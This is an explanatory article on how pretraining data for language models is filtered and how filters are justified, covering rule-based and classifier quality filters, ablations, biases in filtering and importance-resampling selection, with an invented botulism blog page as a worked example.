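# Choosing Which Pretraining Data to Filter, and How to Justify the Choice

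## Pretraining data, filters and the ways a filter can be justified

Pretraining data filtering means discarding part of the text collected for a language model before training begins. Developers do it to get a more capable model for the same money, or to keep dangerous knowledge and bad behaviour out of the model. They discard most of the text they collect. The Allen Institute for AI started with 252.6 billion web documents for its open model family Olmo 3 and had 9.7 billion left before applying any quality score (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

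A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. The pieces are tokens, usually words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes a huge text collection, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that the token that really comes next gets a higher probability. The loss is the average penalty for poor predictions. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

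$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The penalty is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of one half and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred, so a lower penalty means a better prediction. Developers later turn the pretrained model into an assistant through post-training, which includes training it to refuse some requests. Filtering happens earlier and limits what the model has a chance to learn.

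Much of the raw text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived the web since 2008 and shares the archive for free. Its August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages, or 360 tebibytes uncompressed (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*). A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive.

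### From raw pages to a training set

Developers process a web crawl in fairly standard steps. They extract the readable text from the web code, identify its language, delete duplicates, apply hand-written rules on features such as length and repetition, score the remaining documents with a trained classifier, and mix the surviving text with other sources such as program code and scientific papers. The order of the middle steps varies. The Hindi pipeline in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) applies the rules before deduplication and the learned quality filter after it, while the Turkish pipeline in *MoganBert-TR* (2026) deduplicates last.

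Even routine steps, such as extracting text from web pages, can affect how well a model performs. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) extracted text with two dedicated tools and compared the results with the plain-text files that Common Crawl supplies. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each version and averaged its results over 22 benchmark tasks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is a perfect score. The models trained on text from the dedicated tools scored 24.1 and 24.5, while the model trained on Common Crawl's files scored 20.7.

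Rules and a language check cut the Olmo 3 pool from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies left 9.8 billion. A last pass cut passages that recurred across the collection, which removed 14% of the remaining text but few whole documents. Ettinger and colleagues then sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics, with 20 quality bands in each, and decided how much to draw from each group. Web pages supplied 76% of the final 5.93 trillion tokens. Mixing can also repeat text. The pool held 137 billion tokens of code and the final mix held 409 billion, so the average piece of code appears about three times.

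### What a filter is

A filter is a score for each piece of data plus a threshold that decides what to remove. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) calls these two parts a utility function and a selection mechanism. The filter keeps document $x$ if its score $s(x)$ is at least the threshold $\tau$. For example, the Portuguese pipeline in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) sets a threshold of 0.87 on the score from a language identifier. The threshold can also be relative, as when a developer keeps the top tenth of documents by score. A simple rule, such as a minimum and maximum word count, also fits this definition, with the word count as the score.

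The example here is an invented web page, a retired cook's blog post on why badly canned green beans can cause botulism, a poisoning by a bacterial toxin. Extraction removes the menu, adverts and cookie notice, leaving 640 words, which the table follows through a pipeline. The page's scores and the language threshold are also invented, but the thresholds for the four rules are real ones listed in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026).

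| Step | The page's score | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language identification | 0.98 for English | at least 0.80 | stays |
| Deduplication | one near-copy, on a recipe site | keep the most recent copy | stays |
| Length | 640 words | 50 to 100,000 | stays |
| Mean word length | 4.6 letters | 3 to 10 | stays |
| Lines ending in punctuation | 41% | more than 12% | stays |
| Duplicated lines | 5% | at most 30% | stays |
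| Quality classifier | above 88% of documents | top 10% | goes |

The botulism page fails only at the last step, and narrowly. Li and colleagues settled on the top 10% for their own classifier after also trying the top 20%, which would have kept the page. Ettinger and colleagues don't use a single cutoff. One of their example schedules discards the bottom 40% of documents and repeats the top 5% seven times, and it would also keep the page.

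### Quality filters and safety filters

The same page also names a dangerous toxin and the bacterium that produces it, so a safety filter against biological weapons might catch it for that unrelated reason. Such knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes.

Quality filters and safety filters can use all the same methods, but they should change the model in different ways. A quality filter should make the model more capable for the same amount of training compute. A safety filter should make the model worse at something, or less inclined to some behaviour, without affecting the rest. The forget domain is the subject the model should get worse at, such as producing toxins, and the retain domain is what it should still know, such as the rest of biology, medicine and home canning. Judging a safety filter therefore takes at least one measurement for each domain,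 and general benchmarks measure only the retain domain. Li and colleagues note that their own tests do not cover safety.

Precision and recall measure how well a filter sorts documents. Precision is the share of removed documents that should have been removed, and recall is the share of documents that should be removed that the filter catches. Suppose that 1,000 documents in a million describe how to make a toxin, and a filter removes 3,000 documents, including 900 of those 1,000. Its recall is 90% and its precision is 30%, because it missed 100 harmful documents and removed 2,100 harmless ones. Setting a filter to remove more documents usually raises recall and lowers precision.

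Li and colleagues deliberately accepted many false alarms so that they would miss fewer exam questions that had leaked into their training data. They flagged any document containing the last sentence of a question from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, together with one of its answer options. They matched only the last sentence to catch questions with odd formatting. Removing the flagged text barely changed the model's MMLU score, which went from 51.8% to 52.7%, so leaked questions did not explain their results.

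Both numbers describe the sorting of documents. Neither measures what happens to the model.

### The selection problem

Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDM*, state the underlying task as an optimisation problem. Let $D$ be a pool of $n$ documents, $A$ the training procedure, which turns a set of documents into a trained model, and $L$ a measure of that model on which lower is better, such as its loss on a set of target questions. The best training set is

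$$S^* = \arg\min_{S \subseteq D} L(A(S)).$$

In practice the computing budget also limits the size of $S$. Because training is random, $L$ is an average over possible runs. For a safety filter, $L$ has to combine two aims, for instance as the loss on the retain domain minus a multiple of the loss on the forget domain.

A developer cannot find the best subset by trying them all. A pool of $n$ documents has $2^n$ subsets, and learning the value of $L(A(S))$ for any one of them requires training a model on it. Even choosing which of 20 whole sources to include gives about a million combinations. The smallest training run in *DataComp-LM*, for a model of 412 million parameters, takes 26 hours on one H100 graphics processor, so trying every combination would take about 3,100 years on that processor. Engstrom and colleagues faced a far larger choice, from about 217 million passages. A developer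 also cannot use gradient descent on $S$ directly, because, as *RL-Guided Data Selection for Language Model Finetuning* (2025) notes, the objective is not differentiable with respect to $S$.

*Towards Faithful Data Selection* (Inane, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) proved that in the worst case, even a selector with unlimited computing power cannot find a good subset unless it has a validation set (held-out examples for checking the result) far larger than the training set. The proof uses classification problems with many rare categories, only some of which matter at test time. A small subset that teaches everything needed exists, but the selector cannot tell which rare examples belong in it. With $n$ training and $v$ validation examples, the error is at least a constant times $n/(n+v)$, which approaches zero only as $v$ becomes much larger than $n$. The theorem is little reason for despair,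 because the problems are artificial and the constant is tiny (for a selector that keeps a fifth of the data, the lower bound on the error is at most about 0.001 percentage points). But it does rule out a general guarantee that some method will always find the best subset.

The formula also shows why a document's "quality" depends on more than the document. The ranking depends on $L$, because a proof, a poem and a news story can't be ranked against each other until someone names a task. When Ettinger and colleagues swapped their set of benchmarks for one weighted towards mathematics, coding or question answering, their procedure produced a different mix each time. The best choice of data also depends on $A$. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), the best share of the data to keep rises from 3% for small training runs to a projected 30% for runs with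 a thousand times the computing power.

A document's value also depends on what else is in $S$. Li and colleagues added Wikipedia, books, code and other respected sources to several web datasets. This raised the average score by 2.2 points for C4, an older and lightly filtered collection, but lowered it by 1.6 points for their own heavily filtered one. Xu and colleagues accordingly define high-quality data relative to a training run. Under their definition, an example is good if using part of the training budget on it improves the current model on the target measure.

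### Resemblance, ablation and derivation

Since developers cannot compute the best subset, they need some other reason to trust a filter. The easiest reason to give is that the text it keeps resembles good text, or that the text it removes resembles bad text. A filter justified only by this resemblance is a heuristic filter. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to train a classifier to distinguish a small trusted collection from ordinary web text, score every document with it and keep the top-scoring fraction.

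A document's resemblance to a reference text doesn't show that training on it will help the model. The resemblance may even reflect style rather than content. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia and told it to preserve the information. Roughly 5 to 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted, depending on the classifier.

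A filter can also work for a reason other than the one given for it. Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on smaller and smaller fractions of web text, keeping the documents a classifier scored highest. Accuracy on school science questions mostly rose. But for most of the trusted collections, loss on the trusted text fell at first and then rose again, in some cases above its level with no filter. They attribute this to the classifier's score, which rises with the ratio $p_{\text{trusted}}(x)/p_{\text{web}}(x)$, so a document gains as much from being unlike the ordinary web as from being like the trusted text.

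In an ablation, the developer tests a filter's effect on the model directly, by training otherwise identical models with and without the filter and comparing them. In *DataComp-LM*, Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments, fixing the training recipe at each model size and varying only the data. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.7 on the 22 tasks when the trusted text was Wikipedia, and 41.0 when it was instruction-style answers and popular Reddit explanations. This difference would be hard to predict by reading the documents.

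An ablation shows that one filter beat the alternatives tried, at the model size and on the measures tested. It does not show why the filter works or that it is near the best possible. That the result will hold for larger models is a further assumption. Li and colleagues found that scores at 412 million parameters correlated with scores at 7 billion (r = 0.885 across ten datasets). This is encouraging, but they had no models above 7 billion to check and could not sufficiently explore how much results vary between repeated runs. Xu and colleagues still call the evidence for transfer across model scales limited in their October 2026 survey of the field.

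Derivation starts from the objective and works out the rule. Engstrom and colleagues assume that each document $i$ contributes a fixed amount $\theta_i$ to the final loss, whatever else is in the training set (an estimate of its influence, the change in $L$ from adding or removing it). The approximate loss is then a sum,

$$\hat L(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i ,$$

and the best set of $k$ documents consists of the $k$ with the smallest $\theta_i$, because swapping any of them for a document outside the set could not lower the sum. An impossible search has become a sort.

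The proof is valid, but its assumption is false, at least in detail. Two copies of one page get the same $\theta_i$, so the rule can select both, although the second copy adds little. A derivation does not prove that its assumptions hold closely enough for a real model, that the estimates of quantities like $\theta_i$ are accurate, or that $L$ measures what the developer cares about. Inane and colleagues derive their selection rule by treating training as gradient descent with added random noise, which simplifies how models are trained, and in tests on small image collections the rule only matched existing methods. Engstrom and colleagues also had to run ablations to test their rule, and they got better results. On a varied set of benchmarks, models trained on their selection did as well as models given twice the computing power and randomly chosen data.

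## Quality filters built from rules and classifiers

Most developers who document their models build quality filters by writing rules that describe bad text, training a classifier to recognise good text, and keeping the filter versions that produce better small models. They do not derive the filters from an objective. Some of the rules still in use date from 2019 and 2021, and the papers that introduced them do not derive the thresholds.

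### The C4 and Gopher rules

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a 750-gigabyte text collection that Google researchers made from Common Crawl's April 2019 archive. Its filtering rules appear in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). The researchers kept a line only if it had at least three words and ended in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. They deleted every line containing the word "Javascript", because many pages contained warnings to enable Javascript. They discarded a whole page if it had fewer than five sentences, the placeholder phrase "lorem ipsum", a curly bracket or any word from a public list of obscenities. They also kept only pages that a language detector rated at least 99% likely to be English, and they deleted repeated three-sentence passages.

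These rules came from looking at the crawl and from earlier projects that used similar rules. The paper explains the rule against curly brackets, which are common in program code and rare in prose, but not why a page needs five sentences rather than four. The rules are also imprecise. In the invented botulism page, 41% of the lines end in punctuation, so the first rule would delete the other 59%, including any list of ingredients. The curly bracket rule would delete the whole page if a reader's comment contained a single bracket.

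DeepMind wrote a different set of rules for Gopher, a language model it described in *Scaling Language Models* (2021). The rules apply to whole documents, and a document has to pass all of them.

| Measurement | Gopher's limit |
|---|---|
| Words in the document | 50 to 100,000 |
| Mean word length | 3 to 10 characters |
| Hash signs per word, and ellipses per word | at most 0.1 each |
| Lines starting with a bullet point | at most 90% |
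| Lines ending in an ellipsis | at most 30% |
| Words containing a letter | at least 80% |
| Stop words (*the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with*) | at least two of the eight |
| Duplicate lines, and duplicate paragraphs | at most 30% each |
| Characters in duplicate lines, and in duplicate paragraphs | at most 20% each |
| Characters in the most frequent phrase of 2, 3 or 4 words | at most 20%, 18% or 16% |
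| Characters in repeated phrases of 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 words | at most 15%, 14%, 13%, 12%, 11% or 10% |

Stop words are so common that almost any English prose contains them, while a list of search keywords may not contain any. The limits on repeated phrases fall in even steps, which suggests that DeepMind chose them by judgement rather than measurement. DeepMind did test the rules together, by training 1.4-billion-parameter models on 5-gigabyte samples of its web text at successive stages of processing and measuring their loss on three other text collections. The rules lowered the loss dramatically on all three, and removing duplicates lowered it further. This is good evidence for using rules of this kind, but not for any particular number in the table.

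DeepMind considered but rejected a classifier trained on Wikipedia or on pages linked from Reddit, because it could remove some dialects and writing styles from the data. It also rejected ranking documents by the probability that a language model assigns them, partly because repetitive text gets a high probability even when its quality is low.

### Choosing rules by ablation

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, replaced some of this judgement with experiments. They built FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token web dataset, at the AI company Hugging Face. For each version of the data, they trained two 1.71-billion-parameter models on about 28 billion tokens, each with a different random sample of the data and different starting parameters. They then averaged the models' scores on eight benchmarks of common sense, school science and general knowledge. They chose benchmarks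 on which repeated runs differed little, scores rose steadily during training and small models did better than chance. In total they trained over 70 models, which took about 80,000 hours on H100 processors.

Penedo and colleagues started with Gopher's rules at the original thresholds and then tried adding C4's. C4's punctuation rule gave the largest gain of any single rule on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short description, but it removed about 30% of the tokens. The rest of C4's rules together removed about 7% and did slightly better than the punctuation rule alone, so they adopted all of C4's rules except that one.

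They left the filter out because of how much text it removed, but the ablation did not measure the effect of that loss. Both models in such a comparison train on the same number of tokens, so the results do not reflect the smaller pool left by a filter that discards a third of the text.

Penedo and colleagues then used a failed experiment to find new rules. They had deleted duplicates across all 96 crawls at once, starting with the newest, which left only a tenth of a crawl from 2013. A model trained on that tenth did worse than one trained on text recovered from the deleted nine tenths. They computed more than 50 statistics on both sets of text and looked for values that were more common in the worse one, such as fewer than 12% of a document's lines ending in punctuation. This gave them 16 candidate rules, which they cut to three after running ablations.

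| Remove a document if | Tokens removed |
|---|---|
| at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation | 10.14% |
| at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines | 12.47% |
| at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters | 3.73% |

Together the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. A gain this small could be partly due to chance, because the three rules were the best of 16 candidates. If all 16 were useless and their measured gains varied around zero with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of them would still appear to gain about 0.9 points on average. Longer runs on 350 billion tokens partly reduce this concern, because each stage of the pipeline, including the new rules, improved the score there too. But those runs used the same benchmarks, so they cannot show whether the rules help with anything else.

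### How a classifier filter works

A classifier filter ranks web pages by their resemblance to a trusted reference set and keeps the top fraction. For GPT-3, its 2020 model, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as the reference set. For *DataComp-LM*, Li and colleagues used OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with model-written answers, and popular posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. They trained their classifier on about 400,000 documents, half from these sources and half ordinary web pages.

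For the classifier, many developers use fastText, a program simple enough to run on billions of documents. In the version that Li and colleagues used, it gives every word and every pair of neighbouring words a list of numbers $v_i$, averages these lists over the $m$ items in the document, and turns the average into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s(x)=\sigma\!\left(w\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}v_i\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

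Training adjusts $w$ and the $v_i$ so that reference documents score near 1 and ordinary pages near 0. The average keeps no word order except within pairs of neighbouring words, so the score can reflect vocabulary and phrasing but not whether an explanation is correct.

Li and colleagues compared this method with others by training 1.4-billion-parameter models on 28.8 billion tokens each. The scores use the same 22-task scale as before.

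| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Rules and deduplication only | 27.5 |
| Top 20% by number and importance of links to the page | 26.1 |
| Removing documents with similar meaning | 27.1 |
| Classifier on the output of a neural text encoder | 27.2 |
| Asking a language model whether the document is useful | 28.6 |
| Keeping text that a small language model predicts well | 29.0 |
| Keeping text on which a small language model is confident | 29.2 |
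| fastText with the instruction and Reddit reference set | 30.2 |

Only the larger gaps in this table mean much, since repeated runs can also differ. The classifier that needed the least compute still did well, but its advantage depended on the reference set. With a 10% cutoff, 7-billion-parameter models scored 41.0 when the reference set was the instruction and Reddit text, 37.5 when it was an approximation of GPT-3's reference set, and 34.7 when it was only pages linked from Reddit. Keeping the top 15% lowered the 41.0 to 39.8, and keeping the top 20% lowered it to 38.7. On a wider set of 53 tasks, however, the top 15% scored 21.5 and the top 10% scored 21.4, so the choice between them depends on the benchmarks. MMLU scores were of little use at this scale, since they ranged from 24% to 29% and guessing gets 25%.

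Another way to define good text is to have a language model rate it. Penedo and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They told it to add up points for separate criteria and to focus on primary and middle school knowledge, because it might otherwise rate research abstracts highest. Running Llama over all of FineWeb would have cost too much, so they trained a small model on 410,000 of the ratings and tested it on the other 50,000. At a threshold of 3, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 82%. This score measures agreement with Llama's ratings, not whether the pages help anyone learn. QuRating instead has a language model compare two texts at a time and converts its choices into scores.

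The pages rated 3 or higher became FineWeb-Edu. A 1.71-billion-parameter model trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Training on FineWeb instead gave scores of 33% and 46%. Penedo and colleagues chose 3 as a compromise, because stricter filtering helped with knowledge and reasoning but not with tests like HellaSwag. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a threshold of 3 leaves 1.3 trillion tokens, compared with 5.4 trillion for a threshold of 2.

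Li and colleagues also compared the two kinds of classifier filter. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.9 on the 22 tasks when trained on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and 48.9 when trained on their own filtered data. They had used those same tasks when developing their data, which gives it an advantage, but that alone is unlikely to explain a seven-point gap.

### What developers do now

The pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) still applies Gopher's limits on document length, word length, symbols, bullet points, ellipses and stop words, and adds rules of its own, such as a maximum share of unclosed brackets. Other languages need their own stop words, and the number of very frequent words varies. English has one very frequent article, *the*, where German has *der*, *die* and *das*. *FineWeb2* (2025) therefore uses every word above a set frequency in each language as a stop word, instead of a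 fixed number of words, and keeps Gopher's requirement of two stop words per document.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Gopher's rules removed a substantial amount of good material from technical text that the developers had already selected for training. The developers therefore separate technical pages from the rest early on and treat each kind differently. They trained separate quality classifiers for English web pages, science and engineering, and code, but use none for mathematics. For code, they remove a document that fails a rule only if its quality score is also low.

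For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues adapted the method from *DataComp-LM*. They trained a fastText classifier on the same two reference sources plus two collections of chatbot conversations. They set the quality bands within each topic, so a cookery page is compared only with other cookery pages. FineWeb-Edu is also still used as a ready-made dataset. *EngGPT2* (2026) used it for training, together with a mathematics collection filtered by a similar classifier.

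The ablations have become more careful too. Ettinger and colleagues measured the noise in each benchmark by testing the last 50 saved versions of an earlier model, whose scores should hardly differ. They dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models tended to switch between the more common answer and the less common one. For small models, they replaced accuracy on many tasks with the loss on the correct answer, which improves before a model starts getting whole answers right. They also held back four benchmarks until Olmo 3 was finished. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) uses 103 billion tokens to train each 1-billion-parameter test model, almost four times as many as the FineWeb ablations. It reports average accuracy as well as average rank across benchmarks, since ranks can change a lot when scores hardly differ.

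A classifier may also raise a benchmark score by keeping leaked test questions. *Gaperon* (2025) used several quality classifiers to rank benchmark questions among ordinary web documents, and the classifier from *DataComp-LM* put the questions near the top. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring 5% of documents and nearly all the leaked questions are among them, the questions' share of the training data rises about twentyfold.

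Li and colleagues' results fit this concern. They flagged possible MMLU questions in 0.007% of their own documents and 0.009% of FineWeb-Edu's, but in only 0.001% of the documents in Dolma, whose web text was filtered with rules instead of a quality classifier. Many of the flags in all three datasets were false positives, and leaked questions did not explain their own model's MMLU score. A developer who relies on a different benchmark would need to repeat the check.

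### Why classifier filters raise scores

In a 2026 ICML paper, Nait Saada and colleagues found that a stricter classifier filter could raise benchmark scores and still worsen the loss on the reference text. They concluded that the usual explanation for these filters, that they find more text like the reference set, is mostly wrong.

The ratio behind their explanation follows from what an ideal classifier computes. Let $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{web}}(x)$ be the probabilities of document $x$ in the reference set and in the web pool, and let $r(x)$ be the first divided by the second. With equal numbers of examples from each, the best possible score is

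$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)}=\frac{r(x)}{r(x)+1},$$

so ranking by score is ranking by $r$. Suppose that encyclopaedia-style articles make up 30% of a reference set and 10% of the web, while worked exam answers make up 5% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web. The articles have a ratio of 3 and the answers a ratio of 50. A strict filter keeps the answers and discards the articles, although the articles are a much larger part of the reference set. A model trained on the result would get better at exam answers and worse at predicting the rest.

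In general, a filter that keeps documents with $r(x)\ge\tau$ produces training data with the distribution

$$p_{\text{kept}}(x)\;\propto\;\mathbf{1}[r(x)\ge\tau]\,p_{\text{web}}(x)=\frac{\mathbf{1}[r(x)\ge\tau]}{r(x)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is the reference set with its most web-like part deleted and the remainder reweighted. So the classifier in effect filters the reference set as well as the web.

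Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by dividing one reference set, KnowledgePile, into ten parts by classifier score. As they made the filter stricter, the loss on the top tenth kept falling, while the loss on the bottom tenth rose sharply. They also found that fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the top tenth improved its accuracy on the easier ARC questions, but fine-tuning it on the whole set for the same number of tokens did not.

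They then tried a method that does imitate the reference set, by sampling each kind of web document in proportion to how often it appears there. When the reference set was OpenOrca, a large set of instructions and answers, this method gave a lower loss on the reference text than the classifier did but worse benchmark results. It did better than the classifier on the benchmark only when the reference set was the benchmark's own questions.

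They claim that filtered web text can be better training data than the reference set used to filter it. Most reference sets are too small for a fair test, so they made a large one by training a classifier with OpenOrca as the reference and keeping the top 20% of the web pool. They then trained a second classifier with this large set as the reference and kept the top 1%. On a benchmark they do not name, a model trained on the top 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the large reference set.

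The claim goes beyond what the experiment tested. Both training sets are filtered web text, so the results show that a second, much stricter round of filtering improved on the first. They do not show that filtered web text beats a large collection that people wrote or selected with care, because the experiment did not include one.

### A different definition of quality

If resemblance to a reference set does not make text good, something else has to. Nait Saada and colleagues propose a definition based on training. Let $\theta^n_D$ be the parameters of a model after training on $n$ examples from dataset $D$, and let $\mathcal{L}(\theta,D)$ be its loss on $D$. A clean dataset is better "data-conditioned" than a dirty one if

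$$\mathcal{L}(\theta^n_{\text{clean}},D_{\text{dirty}})\le\mathcal{L}(\theta^n_{\text{dirty}},D_{\text{dirty}}).$$

A model trained on the clean text predicts the dirty text at least as well as a model trained on the dirty text. This can happen because real training is imperfect and stops early, so text that is easier to learn from can produce a better model. With perfect training and plenty of data, nothing could beat training on the test distribution.

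They tested the definition on web text in which they had scrambled the word order of some documents. Models trained on data with fewer scrambled documents mostly also did better on data with more of them, as the definition requires, except when the training data had no scrambled documents. The pattern largely held when they extrapolated from models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, although the advantage narrowed with more training data. This suggests that developers could measure data-conditioning with little compute by using small models.

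Classifier scores failed the same test. Nait Saada and colleagues divided web text into bands by score and trained a model on each band. Models trained on average-scoring text did better on the lowest 30% than models trained on the lowest 30%, as one would hope. But they also did better on the top 5% than models trained on the top 5%, so the highest-scoring documents are not the best by this definition. Average text may have worked better because it is more varied.

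Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that quality filtering is useful mainly for removing bad text at scale, not for finding a tiny high-quality subset. Their results support the claim about removing bad text better than the claim about small subsets. Accuracy kept rising for most reference sets as they kept less text, and the best result in the two-round experiment came from a top 1%. Their models were also small and always had enough text left to avoid repetition. Their definition compares datasets by loss and is not yet a filter, so a developer would still need to show that better-conditioned data improves the abilities that matter.

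### Over-filtering and Goodhart's law

The first criticism of classifier filters is that their scores stop being useful when developers rely on them too heavily. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) copied GPT-3's filtering method, using pages linked from Reddit as the reference set, and varied its strictness. The mildest setting discarded 41% of documents and the strictest 93%. Gao trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 gigabytes of text from each of six settings and tested each model on 13 tasks. Some tasks showed no clear trend, but on most of the others, accuracy rose and then fell as the filter became stricter, and the strictest filter was almost never the best. OpenAI had discarded about 98.7% of its documents for GPT-3, more than any of Gao's settings did.

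Gao suggests that this is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people optimise for it. The classifier's score is a proxy for quality, and the top documents may score highly because of superficial features.

Noise in the score cannot explain the whole pattern by itself. Suppose that a document's score is $s=q+e$, where $q$ is its true quality and $e$ is an independent error, both normally distributed around zero with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. Then the expected quality at a given score is

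$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid s]=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,s,$$

which always rises with $s$. A stricter filter would give disappointing gains but no losses. For accuracy to fall, the filter has to be doing something worse, such as discarding whole kinds of text that the model needs.

Gao's second experiment supports that account. The share of book-like documents in the filtered data stayed roughly level until the filter had discarded about 60% of the pool, then dropped sharply. Documents resembling medical abstracts began to disappear earlier. Both declines came before accuracy fell on a related benchmark, which was based on novels for the book-like documents and on medical research for the abstracts.

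Later experiments suggest that filters can sometimes be stricter than Gao's results imply. Li and colleagues got better results from keeping 10% of documents than from keeping 20%, but with a different reference set. Gao used pages linked from Reddit, which gave the worst results of the four reference sets Li and colleagues compared. Nait Saada and colleagues saw accuracy fall under strict filtering only when the reference set was mathematical web pages. The point at which filtering becomes too strict therefore depends on the reference set and the task. Gao expected this and warned against applying the thresholds to other settings. Gao's error bars also cover only the choice of test questions, not differences between training runs, so the exact filtering levels at which performance peaked are uncertain. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that with enough computing power,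 no filter beats leaving the data unfiltered.

### Whose writing scores high

Another criticism is about whose text a filter removes. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's classifier from its published description and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. They chose school newspapers because they could link each one to census data about its area.

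Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. Doubling local home values, quadrupling school size, or adding 17 percentage points to the share of adults with degrees each raised the average score by one point. All the factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had a much larger effect. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points.

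Gururangan and colleagues also compared the classifier's scores with other standards of good writing. News articles from reliable and unreliable outlets scored about the same. Examiners' marks on 12,100 essays from an English language exam correlated only weakly with the classifier's scores (r = 0.12). The scores depended far more on the essay question, with essays about advertising scoring 67 points above those on the comparison topic. Poetry and plays that had won Pulitzer Prizes scored lower than fan fiction.

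Developers can defend the filter on the grounds that it is meant to produce a capable model, not to reward accuracy or literary merit, but only if they measure its effect on all the kinds of language they want the model to handle. The usual benchmarks consist largely of exam questions and short puzzles in standard English. Gururangan and colleagues did not train a language model, so they could not test whether the excluded writing would have helped one. Their sample of school newspapers was also unrepresentative, because it included only schools that used one website template.

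Later audits found similar problems in newer filters. Nait Saada and colleagues found that their OpenOrca classifier gave short documents higher scores because OpenOrca's texts are shorter than most web pages. The bias went away only when they matched the lengths of the ordinary web pages to those of OpenOrca's texts. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz rewrote rejected pages in the style of Wikipedia and got them accepted.

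In tests by Penedo and colleagues, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted Wikipedia, academic papers and program code better than one trained on FineWeb. It was generally worse at predicting Reddit posts and a collection of tweets in African American English. It was also worse on text from 4chan and Gab, two forums known for abusive posts, so the loss seems to affect informal online writing in general, not just one dialect. Ranking documents within topics, as Ettinger and colleagues do, keeps a filter from choosing an election article over a food article because of its topic, but it doesn't help writers whose style differs from the reference set's.

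## Selection rules derived from a stated objective

A developer can also start by writing down what the trained model should do well, and then work out which documents would help. Each selection rule of this type either matches the training text to a target distribution, ranks documents by similarity to benchmark questions, finds websites whose text the better models predict well, or estimates how removing each document would change a target loss. Such a rule is worth using only if, at the same total compute, it outperforms the low-compute fastText classifier that Li and colleagues tuned for *DataComp-LM*.

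### Matching a target distribution

One possible objective is that the selected text should have the same distribution as a target sample. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, used Wikipedia and books as the target for a general model. Their method, DSIR, gives each document the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{pool}}(x)}$$

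and then draws documents at random without repeats, with probabilities proportional to the weights. An ideal classifier ranks documents by this same ratio, but a classifier filter usually keeps only the highest scores. The table compares the two for an invented pool of 10,000 documents, from which a developer wants 100.

| Kind of document | Share of pool | Share of target | Weight | In a DSIR draw of 100 | In the top 100 |
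|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop pages | 70% | 10% | 0.14 | about 10 | 0 |
| Encyclopaedia articles | 25% | 50% | 2 | about 50 | 0 |
| Recipes | 5% | 40% | 8 | about 40 | 100 |

In practice nobody can estimate the probability of a whole document, because nearly every document is unique. Xie and colleagues therefore count its words and pairs of neighbouring words, assign each of these items to one of 10,000 buckets, and treat the items as independent. If $\gamma_j$ is the frequency of bucket $j$ and $z_j(x)$ is the number of the document's items in it, then

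$$\log w(x)=\sum_j z_j(x)\,\log\frac{\gamma_j^{\text{target}}}{\gamma_j^{\text{pool}}}.$$

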